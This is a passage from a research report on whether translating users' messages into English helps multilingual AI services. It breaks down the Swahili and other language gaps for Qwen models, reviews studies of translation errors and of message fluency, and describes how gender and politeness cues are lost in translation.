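Here φU is the part of the gap due to understanding, φT is the part due to writing, and φR is the remainder, attributed to reasoning. If φU or φT is negative, it counts as zero.

Results for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, show why the averaging matters. Taking the answer from the trace raised its Swahili score on school mathematics by only 1.1 points, because its traces contained few correct answers that could be lost in the final response. When the model was given the question in English, the same step added 11.8 points.

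### Where the Swahili gap comes from

On the same school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B scored 29.3% in Swahili with no intervention and 31.7% when the answer came from the trace. With the English version supplied, it scored 88.0%, and with both interventions 90.1%. Its best language was English, at 96.5%, so the gap was 67.2 points. The formulas give

φU = ½[(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6

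φT = ½[(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] ≈ 2.3

φR ≈ 67.2 − 58.6 − 2.3 ≈ 6.4, before rounding.

Misunderstanding therefore accounts for 87% of the Swahili gap. The same calculation gives quite different results in other languages.

| Language | Gap to English, in points | Understanding | Writing | Reasoning (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 68% | 5% | 27% |
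| Bengali | 13.3 | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Thai | 11.4 | 62% | 1% | 37% |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| German | 8.5 | 22% | 0% | 78% |

Across all nine languages other than English, misunderstanding accounts for about 71% of the total gap, but Swahili alone makes up 44% of that gap. In the five high-resource languages (German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and Korean), misunderstanding accounts for only 42%. Kang and colleagues' conclusion that misunderstanding is the main cause therefore applies mostly to languages the model reads poorly.

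The remainder in German may also not be a reasoning problem. The model had the English question in its trace and did nearly all its reasoning in English, so there is no obvious reason for it to calculate worse for a German speaker than for an English one. The German question was still in the prompt and may have distracted the model, or the test's German version may contain mistakes that conflict with the English. The remainder is also small, about eight of the 125 questions.

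Writing the answer in the user's language accounts for little of the gap, partly because the mathematics tests ask only for a number. Even so, the smallest model reached many correct answers in its reasoning trace that it then failed to give in its Swahili response. Writing could account for far more of the gap in a service that gives advice. A translate-first pipeline would instead translate the model's English answer into the user's language.

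Automatic marking also adds some noise. On problems of medium difficulty, taking the answer from the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's average from 65.6% to 60.3%. Kang and colleagues read some of these traces and found correct answers that the marking program had marked wrong because of their phrasing.

### How much a real translator could recover

If misreading is the problem, models should reason worst in the languages they translate worst. Kang and colleagues had five models translate standard sentences from ten languages into English, and GPT-4.1 rated the translations from 0 to 100. They compared these ratings with each model's school mathematics score in the same language, as a fraction of its score in its best language. The correlation was 0.951, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

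Scarce training text could weaken both translation and reasoning, so the correlation alone does not show that one causes the other. The intervention is stronger evidence, because most of the Swahili gap disappeared when the same model was given the question in English.

However, the English version was the original question, so 88.0% is close to the upper limit of what the model could score with a real translation. When GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili questions, the model still gained 56.0 of the possible 58.7 points, a much larger share than in Telugu.

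The original English wording has other advantages over a translation. It avoids any mistakes in the test's Swahili version, which a translator would carry into English. The model may also have seen it during training and could then solve some of the questions partly from memory. Some of the questions come from the school mathematics set that Shi and colleagues had translated in 2022, and Skorobogat and colleagues do not consider that set free of contamination, meaning that its questions may have ended up in training data.

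### Errors on competition problems

Skorobogat and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tested Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, on MT-AIME24, a set of 2024 American competition problems translated into other languages. They sorted all its errors in 11 languages by hand, separating misread questions from faulty logic and arithmetic.

Most of the errors were in logic or arithmetic, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. When the team repeated the analysis with four other models, misreading rarely caused more than 25% of the errors in any language. This suggests that translating the messages into English would have prevented few of the errors.

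The percentages may be based on few errors, though. The 2024 competition had only 30 problems, so a model that solves most of them leaves only a handful of mistakes to classify in each language, and "all" could mean three out of three.

It can also be hard to tell a misreading from a reasoning error. In the Hindi problem about letters to pen pals, QwQ-32B left out "to each of them" when it restated the question in English. Comparing the trace with the Hindi would reveal a misreading, but someone who read only the English calculation might blame careless reasoning.

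### Why both findings can be right

Kang and colleagues ask why a model does worse in Swahili than in its best language, while Skorobogat and colleagues sort all of a model's wrong answers, including those to questions it would also get wrong in English. A model gives many such answers in every language on a hard test.

Kang and colleagues' own scores allow both calculations. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results in Swahili. The last column gives the net share of wrong answers that disappeared when the model received the English version.

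| Test | Original question | English supplied | Share of the gap due to understanding | Share of all errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 29.3% | 88.0% | 87% | 83% |
| Medium-difficulty mathematics | 45.6% | 67.5% | 77% | 40% |
| Hardest mathematics, including competition problems | 28.8% | 50.4% | 86% | 30% |
| Science and mathematics exam questions | 53.6% | 73.5% | 85% | 43% |

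On the hardest mathematics problems, misunderstanding explains 86% of the gap between Swahili and English, yet supplying an English version of the problem removes only 30% of the errors. In German, it doesn't reduce the errors, since the model scored 51.2% with and without the English version. Sorting the German errors by hand would probably have given much the same result as Skorobogat and colleagues found in French.

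Difficulty therefore matters mainly because it adds errors unrelated to language. It does not seem to increase reasoning's share of the gap between languages, since Kang and colleagues found no consistent trend in that share as the mathematics got harder.

Model size makes a clearer difference. The next table shows the Swahili results when the team gave five models the English version.

| Model | School mathematics, original | School mathematics, English supplied | Gain, school mathematics | Gain, hardest mathematics |
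|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.2% | 67.7% | 60.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.3% | 88.0% | 58.7 points | 21.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 93.3% | 32.0 points | 16.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 92.0% | 18.7 points | 13.3 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 88.8% | 10.1 points | 7.4 points |

The gain on school mathematics fell by two-thirds from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion-parameter model. On the hardest problems, the smallest model gained less than the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, probably because it could solve only a third of them even in English. With gpt-oss-20b, misunderstanding explained only 55% of the Swahili gap on school mathematics. Qwen3-235B is about 17 times the size of the largest Qwen model in the table, so it probably misreads far fewer questions, even in languages the smaller models handle poorly.

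The language also matters. In Thai, supplying English removed about 10% of Qwen3-4B's errors on the hardest mathematics and 4% of Qwen3-14B's, so it is unsurprising that Skorobogat and colleagues found no misreadings in Thai with a much larger model. Swahili is a tougher test, since supplying English still removed 24% of Qwen3-14B's errors in that language.

A developer could run a similar check on a service by collecting questions the model got wrong and asking them again with a good English translation. If an answer is still wrong, the problem is probably one that translation can't solve. Doubts in the model's trace, like those that *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* reports, are another clue.

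### Facts the model does not have

Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted Qwen3-235B's errors on factual questions, using INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge with questions originally written in each language. Most of the errors were wrong or missing facts, including more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese. With four other models, misreading rarely caused more than 10% of the errors.

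A model that gets a fact wrong in Bengali might still recall it in English. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that such a model does not know the fact in English either, because models reason in English whatever the language of the question. But they report in their appendix that Qwen3-235B reasoned entirely in the question's language on INCLUDE, so its errors there do not show what it would have recalled in English.

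Translation could therefore help a model recall some facts but hinder its recall of others. On local questions, several of the stronger models that Hupkes and Bogoychev tested recalled more in the original language. If the model lacks the fact in both languages, the service has to supply it, for example by searching a farming manual.

### How far the leading models still trail English

The strongest models now score only slightly lower on exam questions in other languages than in English, even in languages where smaller models struggle. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* compares four Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU in English and 14 other languages. The table shows how far each model's scores fall below its English score, as a share of the English score.

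| Claude model | Spanish | German | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 6.0% | 13.0% |

Yoruba is the only language in which Fable 5.2 scores more than 1% below its English result. Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, and 6% lower in Swahili. A service that chooses a smaller model to save money may therefore still perform substantially worse in some languages than in English.

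Older models did much worse in Yoruba. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 94.8% in English, 86.5% in Swahili, 75.4% in Hausa, 71.4% in Amharic and 65.8% in Yoruba. Its Yoruba score was 69% of its English score. This comparison with Claude gives only a rough idea of the progress since 2024, because the tests and developers differ.

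Wu and colleagues gave their model untranslated Global-MMLU questions with English instructions. Its Yoruba score was 73% of its Chinese score, whereas Fable 5.2's scores in the two languages are almost equal.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash still had trouble writing in some languages. In Skorobogat and colleagues' round-trip translation test, it averaged 91.0 on the MQM scale for chains of high-resource languages, 84.4 for African languages and 66.4 for South American ones. Errors build up along a chain, so these scores do not describe any single language, but the South American average is well below 80, the score the team treats as fit for use.

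Anthropic first included the accuracy gap between English and low-resource languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 still warns that output quality varies by language.

The percentages for the newer Claude models come from favourable conditions. The models reasoned at the highest effort setting, which a service might avoid because of the cost and delay. Anthropic also left out questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered. These made up to 1.7% of the total for any score, slightly more than Fable 5.2's whole gap in Yoruba. The questions are multiple-choice, so the scores do not measure how well a model writes an explanation in Yoruba.

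Real messages may also be harder to read than exam questions. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in a language's usual script, but a service can't count on its users to type Hindi in Devanagari.

Even so, a gap this small leaves little room for translation errors. Suppose that Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 both score 0.90 on clean English questions, and 0.30 when translation loses something essential. To improve their scores, translation from Yoruba would have to preserve what the answer depends on in about 98% of questions for Fable 5.2 and 80% for Haiku 5.5. On similar assumptions, DeepSeek-v3.1's own translations from Yoruba did so in about 55% of questions.

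## How translation errors and awkward English change the answer

Some translation errors change the meaning of the user's message, so the model answers a different question. Awkward English can also lower the quality of the answer, even when the translation keeps the meaning.

### Errors that change the question

Dropping a "not" in translation can reverse the correct answer. Suppose a mother writes in Swahili that her daughter has had no fever since yesterday, and asks whether the girl can go back to school. Swahili puts the negative inside the verb, so *amepata homa* means "she has had a fever" and *hajapata homa* means "she has not had a fever". If the translation drops the negative, the model receives a message that the girl has had a fever since yesterday, and the correct answer changes from yes to no.

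When translation reverses a yes-or-no question, a stronger model is more likely to give the wrong answer. If it answers 90% of clean yes-or-no questions correctly, it will give the answer the mother needed only 10% of the time. This lowers g in the trade-off formula from the 0.30 assumed earlier to 0.10. For a language in which the model scores 0.50 without translation, m must then exceed 0.50 instead of 0.33 for translation to help.

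Professional translators also make errors that change a problem's meaning. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) checked the translated school mathematics problems from Shi and colleagues in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. One problem asked how many girls were not in the girl scouts, and the German version left out "not". A second translation changed rounding prices to the nearest dollar into rounding them up, and a third turned "5 less" into "5 times less". In a fourth, "Tuesday" became "Thursday", but most models worked out the intended day and solved the problem. The other three errors were harder to notice because the German problems still made sense.

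Names cause trouble because the translator has to recognise them first. Chinese has no capital letters, and the characters in the name Xia Yuyu also mean "summer" and "rain". In an example from Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), the company's previous translation model translated the name as "the summer rains". Japanese place names are also difficult because the same characters can have several pronunciations. *ATD-Trans* (2026), a collection of translated Japanese travel writing, gives the example of Minotoguchi, which Llama 3.1 70B rendered as "Minamidobuchi". A version of the model with extra training in Japanese got it right. With the wrong name in the translation, a traveller who asked about buses from Minotoguchi could get an answer about a place that doesn't exist.

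In *Cultivar* (2026), errors in names, idioms, cultural references, numbers, units and the spelling of Chinese words in Latin letters together far outnumbered ordinary mistranslations from Chinese into English. A translator can therefore handle a message's grammar well and still get wrong the one word the answer depends on.

Idioms remain difficult even for strong models. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tests eight models on material from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel full of allusions. The best models mistranslated between 25% and 36% of the cases. Few users write with so many allusions, so this is closer to an upper limit than to a typical error rate.

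Chinese and Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, but English usually needs one. A woman who has been describing her mother's illness might write only "forgot the morning tablets, take two tonight?" A translator that sees only this message would probably add "I", and the model would give advice for the wrong patient. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) includes missing subjects, missing objects and wrongly assigned pronouns among eight errors that matter to people who use the translations. The list comes from scholars who had tried model translation in their own research.

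Translation systems differ more in quality on technical terms than on everyday text. *HardMTBench* (2026) tests translation between Chinese and English in 12 specialist fields. The scores of the 22 systems it compares were about twice as far apart as on a standard general test, and the systems ranked differently. In *Hy-MT3*, Microsoft Translator scored 8 points below Tencent's largest new model on general sentences into and out of Chinese, but 18 points below it on HardMTBench. A farm or health service that chose its translator by general scores could therefore underestimate how much worse a weaker system would be at translating technical terms.

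Messages that mix languages contain words that look the same in both. In Hindi typed in Latin letters, *do* means "two", so *doctor ne do tablet kaha* means "the doctor said two tablets". A translator that mistakes *do* for the English verb loses the dose. Researchers often remove such messages from their data, so error rates for them are hard to find. PaLM 2 lost 21 points when Google translated Latin-letter Hindi, which suggests that the error rates could be high.

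### How often translators get the meaning wrong

Recent counts by people of errors in translation into English are scarce. The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT (2026), runs the field's main annual comparison, and its 2026 plan covers 23 translation directions, none into English. People marked 561,481 errors for that comparison, according to *In the Blind* (2026), but the published data do not record each error's type.

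Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (January 2026) describes versions of the open model Gemma 3 that Google trained further for translation. Professional translators used MQM to mark the errors in translations for ten language pairs, one of them into English. In this version of MQM, each error adds penalty points, so lower scores are better, unlike with the 100-point scores from Skorobogat and colleagues.

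| Language pair | TranslateGemma 27B | TranslateGemma 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Italian | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| English to German | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| English to Marathi | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| English to Korean | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| English to Swahili | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| English to Chinese | 6.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Serbian | 8.7 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
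| Czech to German | 10.3 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Japanese to English | 13.4 | 15.7 | 11.6 |

Japanese-to-English translation has the worst score for the two larger models, and only Serbian is worse for the smallest. The extra training raised the Japanese-to-English penalty from 11.6 to 13.4 for models of the same size. Under the usual MQM weights, a major error adds five points, so 13.4 is about the penalty for three major errors. Google's researchers traced the increase to mistranslated names, while other types of error became less common.

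The rows don't strictly rank the languages, because the texts and the translators who marked them differed. The texts also included chapters from novels, which are harder to translate than most questions to a chatbot. Still, a developer who relied on automatic scores would not have seen that the model had become worse at translating names from Japanese, because those scores improved in all 55 language pairs that Google tested.

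The November 2026 figures in *Hy-MT3* cover 5,000 real-world texts in ten subject areas, including medicine, law and finance. They include translations into languages other than English. Two language models checked the output of Tencent's largest translation model and its predecessor for errors. The table shows the share of translations with at least one error of each type.

| Type of error | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
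|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Not following the translation instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |

Translators now leave out or invent much less, but nearly a third of the texts still contained a mistranslation. Many of these errors were probably small, since only 2.2% of the translations scored below 60 out of 100. The counts are also approximate. When Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score 651 translations between Chinese and English, their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. The model judges were more consistent, but they agreed with English experts on which of two translations was better only 60% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the annotators.

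For smaller languages, translating into English is easier than translating out of it. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's translation models for more than 1,600 languages. The team estimates that these models raise the number of languages that translation systems understand "sufficiently well" from about 200 to over 400. Older models could often translate from a little-supported language but not into it. For speakers of these languages, translating the answer back may therefore be a bigger obstacle than translating their message into English.

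### What these errors cost in accuracy

Most translation errors do not change the answer. The best estimate of how many do comes from Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*. They studied translation in the opposite direction, using English test questions that the translation service DeepL had put into 20 European languages. Some of the errors they found show how little has to change:

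- In French, "wrong" in a question about morality became *faux*, which means factually false.
- In Danish, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time.
- In Slovenian, feet became metres but the numbers stayed the same, which spoiled the calculation.

The team had language models mark the errors in each translated question, then recorded whether eight other models answered it correctly. A question with a translation error might also be harder in English, so they took account of that in a regression:

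Pr(correct) = σ(β<sub>T</sub>·T + β<sub>S</sub>·S + β<sub>E</sub>·E + C).

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original contains a fault, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. Each is 0 otherwise. C adjusts for the language, the test and the model, and σ turns the total into a probability.

Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation contained an error, depending on which model marked the errors. On questions that the answering model had solved in English, it was 6 to 11 points lower. GPT-5.2, whose marks agreed best with those of professional translators, found errors in 63% of cases, and accuracy was 6.76 points lower in those cases. Averaged over all questions, translation errors therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.63 × 6.76 = 4.3 points.

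This result helps estimate m in the trade-off formula. With the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.30 assumed earlier, a loss of 4.3 points means that m is about 0.93. Translation would have lost something essential in only 7% of questions, although 63% contained an error. For many current models, an m of 0.93 is still too low for translation to help. With German questions, m would have to exceed 0.96 for Haiku 5.5 and 0.99 for Fable 5.2.

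Translating users' messages into English might give better or worse results than these. The models that Thellmann and colleagues tested had to handle both translation errors and a language other than English, whereas a model in a translate-first pipeline reads English. Users' messages are also often less carefully written than test questions. GPT-5.2's marking agreed imperfectly with the professionals', scoring 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study shows that errors and wrong answers occur together, after allowing for the factors in the formula, but not that the errors cause the wrong answers.

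In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model given the correct evidence for each claim scored 17.9% in Romanian, 50.5% after machine translation into English, and 80% on English originals. Translation raised its score in Greek from 24.7% to 64.2%. A Qwen model gained only 8 points from translation in Romanian and 4 in Greek. The study attributes part of the 30-point gap between Llama's scores on translated Romanian and original English to oversimplified wording and lost context. That gap is far larger than 4.3 points, but it may also include differences between the original English and Romanian texts.

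### When the meaning survives but the English is clumsy

Clumsy wording is hard to study on its own because it often blurs the meaning too. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate the two by producing the same request at several levels of fluency. They collected about 174,000 opening messages in English and Chinese from public records of chatbot conversations. All asked for help with writing, such as drafting an email, editing a text or writing a story.

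The team then had Qwen3-32B translate Chinese messages into English while imitating writers of different abilities. They set the levels with a scale for marking English learners' essays, which gives 1 to 4 points for each of five qualities: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). For each message, they requested four translations with the same level for all five qualities and ten with random mixtures, such as good spelling and poor organisation. After removing faulty output, they had 190,911 English versions. They named the dataset FABLE (unrelated to Anthropic's Fable models).

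One message at the lowest level begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". A more fluent version begins, "Your foreign friend is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates", and a person would understand either one.

The team gave 5,000 of these English versions to 34 open models. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, also rated every answer from 1 to 5. For the rating, the team gave it a clean translation of the original message instead of the clumsy one, so an answer got a high rating only if it met the original request.

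Zhou and colleagues estimated the effect of fluency with a second regression:

Q = α + β<sub>C</sub>·C + β<sub>V</sub>·V + β<sub>L</sub>·L + β<sub>M</sub>·M + β<sub>S</sub>·log₁₀(S) + controls.

Q is the quality of the answer. C, V, L and M are the message's scores for content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. The controls cover message length, answer length and model family. The team left out the score for organisation because it overlapped too much with the others.

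One extra point on any of the four qualities was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. The effects of the four qualities add up, so one extra point on all four would raise the answer's score by 0.26 to 0.46 points, more than the gain of about 0.21 points from a model ten times larger.

### What models copy from a message

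Zhou and colleagues found that spelling and grammar mistakes in a message had little effect on the number of mistakes in the model's answer. But messages with thin content, weak organisation or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with lower writing scores.

The table shows the direction of each effect. Only three models took part in the last two comparisons: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

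| Quality of the message | Quality of the answer, 34 models | Writing in the answer, 3 models | Quality of the answer for similar requests, 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Better | Better | Better |
| Organisation | Left out | Better | No clear effect |
| Vocabulary | Slightly better | Better | Better |
| Grammar | Slightly better | Worse | Worse |
| Mechanics | Better | Worse | Better |

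For the last column, the team paired real Chinese messages that asked for nearly the same thing, translated them at different levels of fluency and compared the answers. More fluent messages generally got better answers, but better grammar went with worse ones. This is more likely because the five scores tend to rise together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects, than because correct grammar confuses a model. The team had removed organisation from the main analysis because of this overlap but kept it in both three-model comparisons. The finding that fluency helps overall is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single quality.

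Grammar and mechanics mattered less in requests for translation than in other tasks. When users asked for fiction, requests with a richer vocabulary got slightly worse answers.

### How far the findings apply to translated messages

FABLE's translator was told to write badly, unlike a service's translator, which is meant to produce good English. For the lowest level of content, it was told to make the ideas vague, off-topic or too thin to judge. Following those instructions removes meaning as well as style, which would lower the answer's score because the judge compared each answer with the original request. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning. It is somewhat reassuring that translations with lower levels of content did not get lower ratings, though the sample was small.

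The judge is another weak point, since its ratings of 100 answers had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two people's ratings. Random errors would mostly add noise to the results, but a tendency to rate longer or more polished answers higher could bias them. The study also tested only one source language and only the first answer in each conversation, and it left out messages that mixed languages.

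A modern translator seldom misspells words, so poor mechanics would rarely weaken the answers in a translate-first pipeline. Weak organisation is more likely to carry over, because a translator usually keeps the order of the original. But a rambling message in Chinese might also get a weaker answer without translation, and FABLE has no answers to the Chinese originals for comparison. Its results probably apply more to people who write to a model in English themselves.

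### Native and non-native writers

For *Native Design Bias* (2025), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 English prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers and gave them to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Each writer saw a task and the answer the model should give, then wrote the missing part of the prompt. In one task, the model had to choose the best reason why "We eat many people" makes no sense. The writers supplied three reasons and had to make the third the best. A native speaker's third reason was that eating other humans would be cannibalism, and GPT-4o chose it. A non-native speaker's third reason was "Eating people is a crime", but GPT-4o chose that writer's second one, "People can't be eaten".

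Reusens and colleagues compared native speakers who had learned English from people in Western countries, other native speakers, and non-native speakers. On tasks with one right answer, the models did slightly better with the first group than with the other two, which had about the same results. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for all native speakers together and 93% for non-native speakers. None of the other four models showed a gap of more than one point.

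Western native speakers got the worst results when the models guessed a star rating from a product review. The models tended to read their reviews as more positive than the writers intended. On open-ended tasks, such as writing an article from a title, Reusens and colleagues found little difference between the groups.

That last result seems to conflict with FABLE, where fluency mattered on open-ended tasks. The quality of the writers' English probably explains much of the difference. Most writers in the study by Reusens and colleagues rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale, whereas FABLE includes very poor English. Reusens and colleagues' judge also rated how fluent, coherent and relevant the answers were, while FABLE's judge checked them against a clean version of the request. A fluent answer to a misunderstood request could therefore score well in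 Reusens and colleagues' study but badly in FABLE.

Reusens and colleagues also told the models whether the writer was a native speaker. On tasks with one right answer, the models did worse when told that the writer was non-native, whether or not this was true. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes switched to Spanish, French or Indonesian. A service that adds a note about the user's original language, to help the model account for what translation may have hidden, should therefore test the note's wording. These models are old, and newer ones may react differently.

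### Writing in English without a translator

Many users who could rely on translation can also write some English, and the results suggest that those who write it well should do so. GPT-4o lost about one point of accuracy with non-native writers, most of them advanced, while translation errors lowered accuracy by 4.3 points in the study by Thellmann and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the direction of translation differ. But users who write in English can avoid some translation errors, such as a lost "not" or a misspelled name, because they know what they meant and can usually spell their own names in Latin letters.

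Translation looks more attractive for people with weak English. FABLE estimates that moving from level 2 to level 4 in content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics would raise the quality of an answer by about 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 5. A good translator could provide much of the improvement in grammar and mechanics. It might also help with content if people explain a problem more fully in their own language than in English. Mistranslations would offset some of the gain, and these users are less able to notice them.

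A direct test would have the same people make the same request both ways. Reusens and colleagues' dataset could be a starting point because it includes translations of its prompts into eight other languages, but they analysed only the answers to the English prompts.

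## What translation removes or invents about the speaker

In many languages, everyday verbs and pronouns carry cues about the writer, such as gender or politeness, where English has only one form. Most of these cues disappear when a service translates a message into English. When the service translates the answer back, it has to restore some of them with no record of what they were.

### Cues that English grammar does not carry

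| Cue | Example | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's gender | Russian *ya plakala* (a woman) or *ya plakal* (a man) | "I cried" |
| Familiar or formal "you" | French *tu es* or *vous êtes* | "you are" |
| Respect for the listener | Korean *gamnida*, *gayo* or *ga*, from more to less formal | "I'm going" |
| Respect for someone else | Bengali *tini* (respected) or *shey* | "he" or "she" |
| Kinship terms | Korean *eonni* (a woman's older sister) or *nuna* (a man's) | "my sister" |
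| Dialect | Bavarian *I woaß ned*, standard German *Ich weiß nicht* | "I don't know" |
| Mixed languages | Hindi with English, *boss ko email bhejna hai* | "I need to email the boss" |

Slavic languages mark gender in many places. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023), which tests translation systems for gender stereotypes, gives the Russian example in the table and another from Slovak, where "I am emotional" is *Som emotívna* for a woman and *Som emotívny* for a man. *EuroGEST* (2025) notes that in Dutch everyone says *Ik ben emotioneel*. Whether a verb shows gender can also depend on its tense. Russian verbs show it in the past tense but not in the present, while Hindi verbs often show it in both.

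Korean verb endings show the relationship between speaker and listener. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles, two of which people now use less. Four depend on the two people's social positions, and the other two suggest some closeness. According to *LoCar* (2026), which tests in-car assistants, the formal *hapsyo* style is typical between strangers or as a sign of high respect. According to *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025), both the pronoun and the verb must show respect for a third person in formal written Bengali, whereas adding *-ji* to a name in Hindi is optional.

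Dialect and language mixing are less precise clues about the speaker. They may suggest where a person grew up, how formal the situation is or which community they belong to, but a listener can easily guess wrong. A translator normally turns both into standard English.

### One request through the pipeline

Suppose a Russian woman asks how to tell her boss that she didn't finish a report in time: *Podskazhite, kak skazat' nachal'nitse, chto ya ne uspela zakonchit' otchyot?* The verb *uspela* ("managed") shows the writer is a woman, since a man would write *uspel*. *Nachal'nitse* shows the boss is a woman too. *Podskazhite* is the polite form of "tell me"; she might write *podskazhi* to a friend.

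A good English translation is "Can you tell me how to tell my boss that I didn't finish the report in time?" It has no mistakes but loses all three cues. The model's suggested message is "I'm sorry, I didn't finish the report in time. I should have told you sooner."

The return translation now needs a gender for "I". If it uses the masculine, the woman receives *Izvinite, ya ne uspel zakonchit' otchyot. Ya dolzhen byl skazat' vam ran'she.* Three words (*uspel*, *dolzhen* and *byl*) are wrong for her, and she has to correct each one before sending it. She will probably notice, because the error is about her and in her own language. But if she copies the text in a hurry, her boss will receive an apology that seems to come from a man. The model may also have advised her to "talk to him", in which case the Russian would refer to her boss as a man too.

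In Russian, the form of address affects how many such guesses the translator has to make. "You did the right thing" needs a masculine or feminine verb with the familiar *ty* (*sdelal* or *sdelala*), but the polite *vy* takes the same plural verb for everyone (*sdelali*). An informal default like the one in the Layer Swap prompt would therefore lead to more guesses about gender than a formal one.

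In Polish, the assistant also needs a gender when it refers to itself in the past tense. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) notes that a model writing Polish may copy the user's gender or switch between genders, and that Polish speakers notice the switch. This can happen without translation, but a translator that handles each reply separately may also cause switching by choosing a different gender each time.

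### How much of a writer's style survives

Some signs of a speaker's gender are habits of style, such as how often the speaker uses certain common words. In *Personalized Machine Translation*, Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) measured how well these signs survive translation. They used European Parliament speeches in English, French and German, labelled with the speaker's gender, and a set of TED talks in English.

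The team divided the text into chunks of about 1,000 words and punctuation marks, with 370 chunks from each gender, and trained a program to tell the two groups apart. The program used only function words (such as "also" and "must") and sequences of three parts of speech, so it couldn't rely on a speech's topic. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Speeches | Original | Human translation | Machine translation | Gender-aware machine translation |
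|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, French to English | 81.4% | 75.0% | 77.6% | 81.4% |
| Parliament, German to English | 76.1% | 68.2% | 69.6% | 76.6% |
| Parliament, English to French | 77.3% | 56.5% | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Parliament, English to German | 77.1% | 59.7% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| TED, English to French | 80.4% | 73.8% | 70.7% | 77.7% |

Both kinds of translation weakened the signal. Human translators weakened it more in the parliamentary speeches, perhaps because editors had revised the texts heavily or because the translators left traces of their own style. The loss was much smaller when translating into English, the direction a user's message takes. If the signal is measured as accuracy above the 50% that guessing would give, machine translation kept about 88% of it from French and 75% from German.

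A language model may still misread the signs of a speaker's gender that survive translation. Rabinovich and colleagues trained a separate program on each kind of text, including English translated from French, to learn what distinguishes women's speech from men's. In the translations, the distinguishing features came mostly from French. "Must" was typical of women in the translated speeches, because French women used *doit* and *doivent* more, but typical of men in speeches originally given in English. A model trained mostly on original English could therefore take "must" in a translation as a sign of the wrong gender.

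These results probably have little bearing on a single chat message, which is far shorter than 1,000 words. They also have little bearing on verb endings like the one on *uspela*, which the program was not designed to use. A single such ending can reveal the writer's gender, which English verbs don't mark.

The last column of the table shows the better of two systems that the team trained partly on separate sets of speeches by men and women. Both systems restored signs of the speaker's gender by choosing words typical of that gender, with almost no change in the standard translation score. For one male French speaker, *vraiment* became "exactly" instead of "really", a word women used more in English. The German speeches became slightly easier to classify by gender in English than in the original. The systems gave each speaker the average style of a group, which may not have been that person's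 own style.

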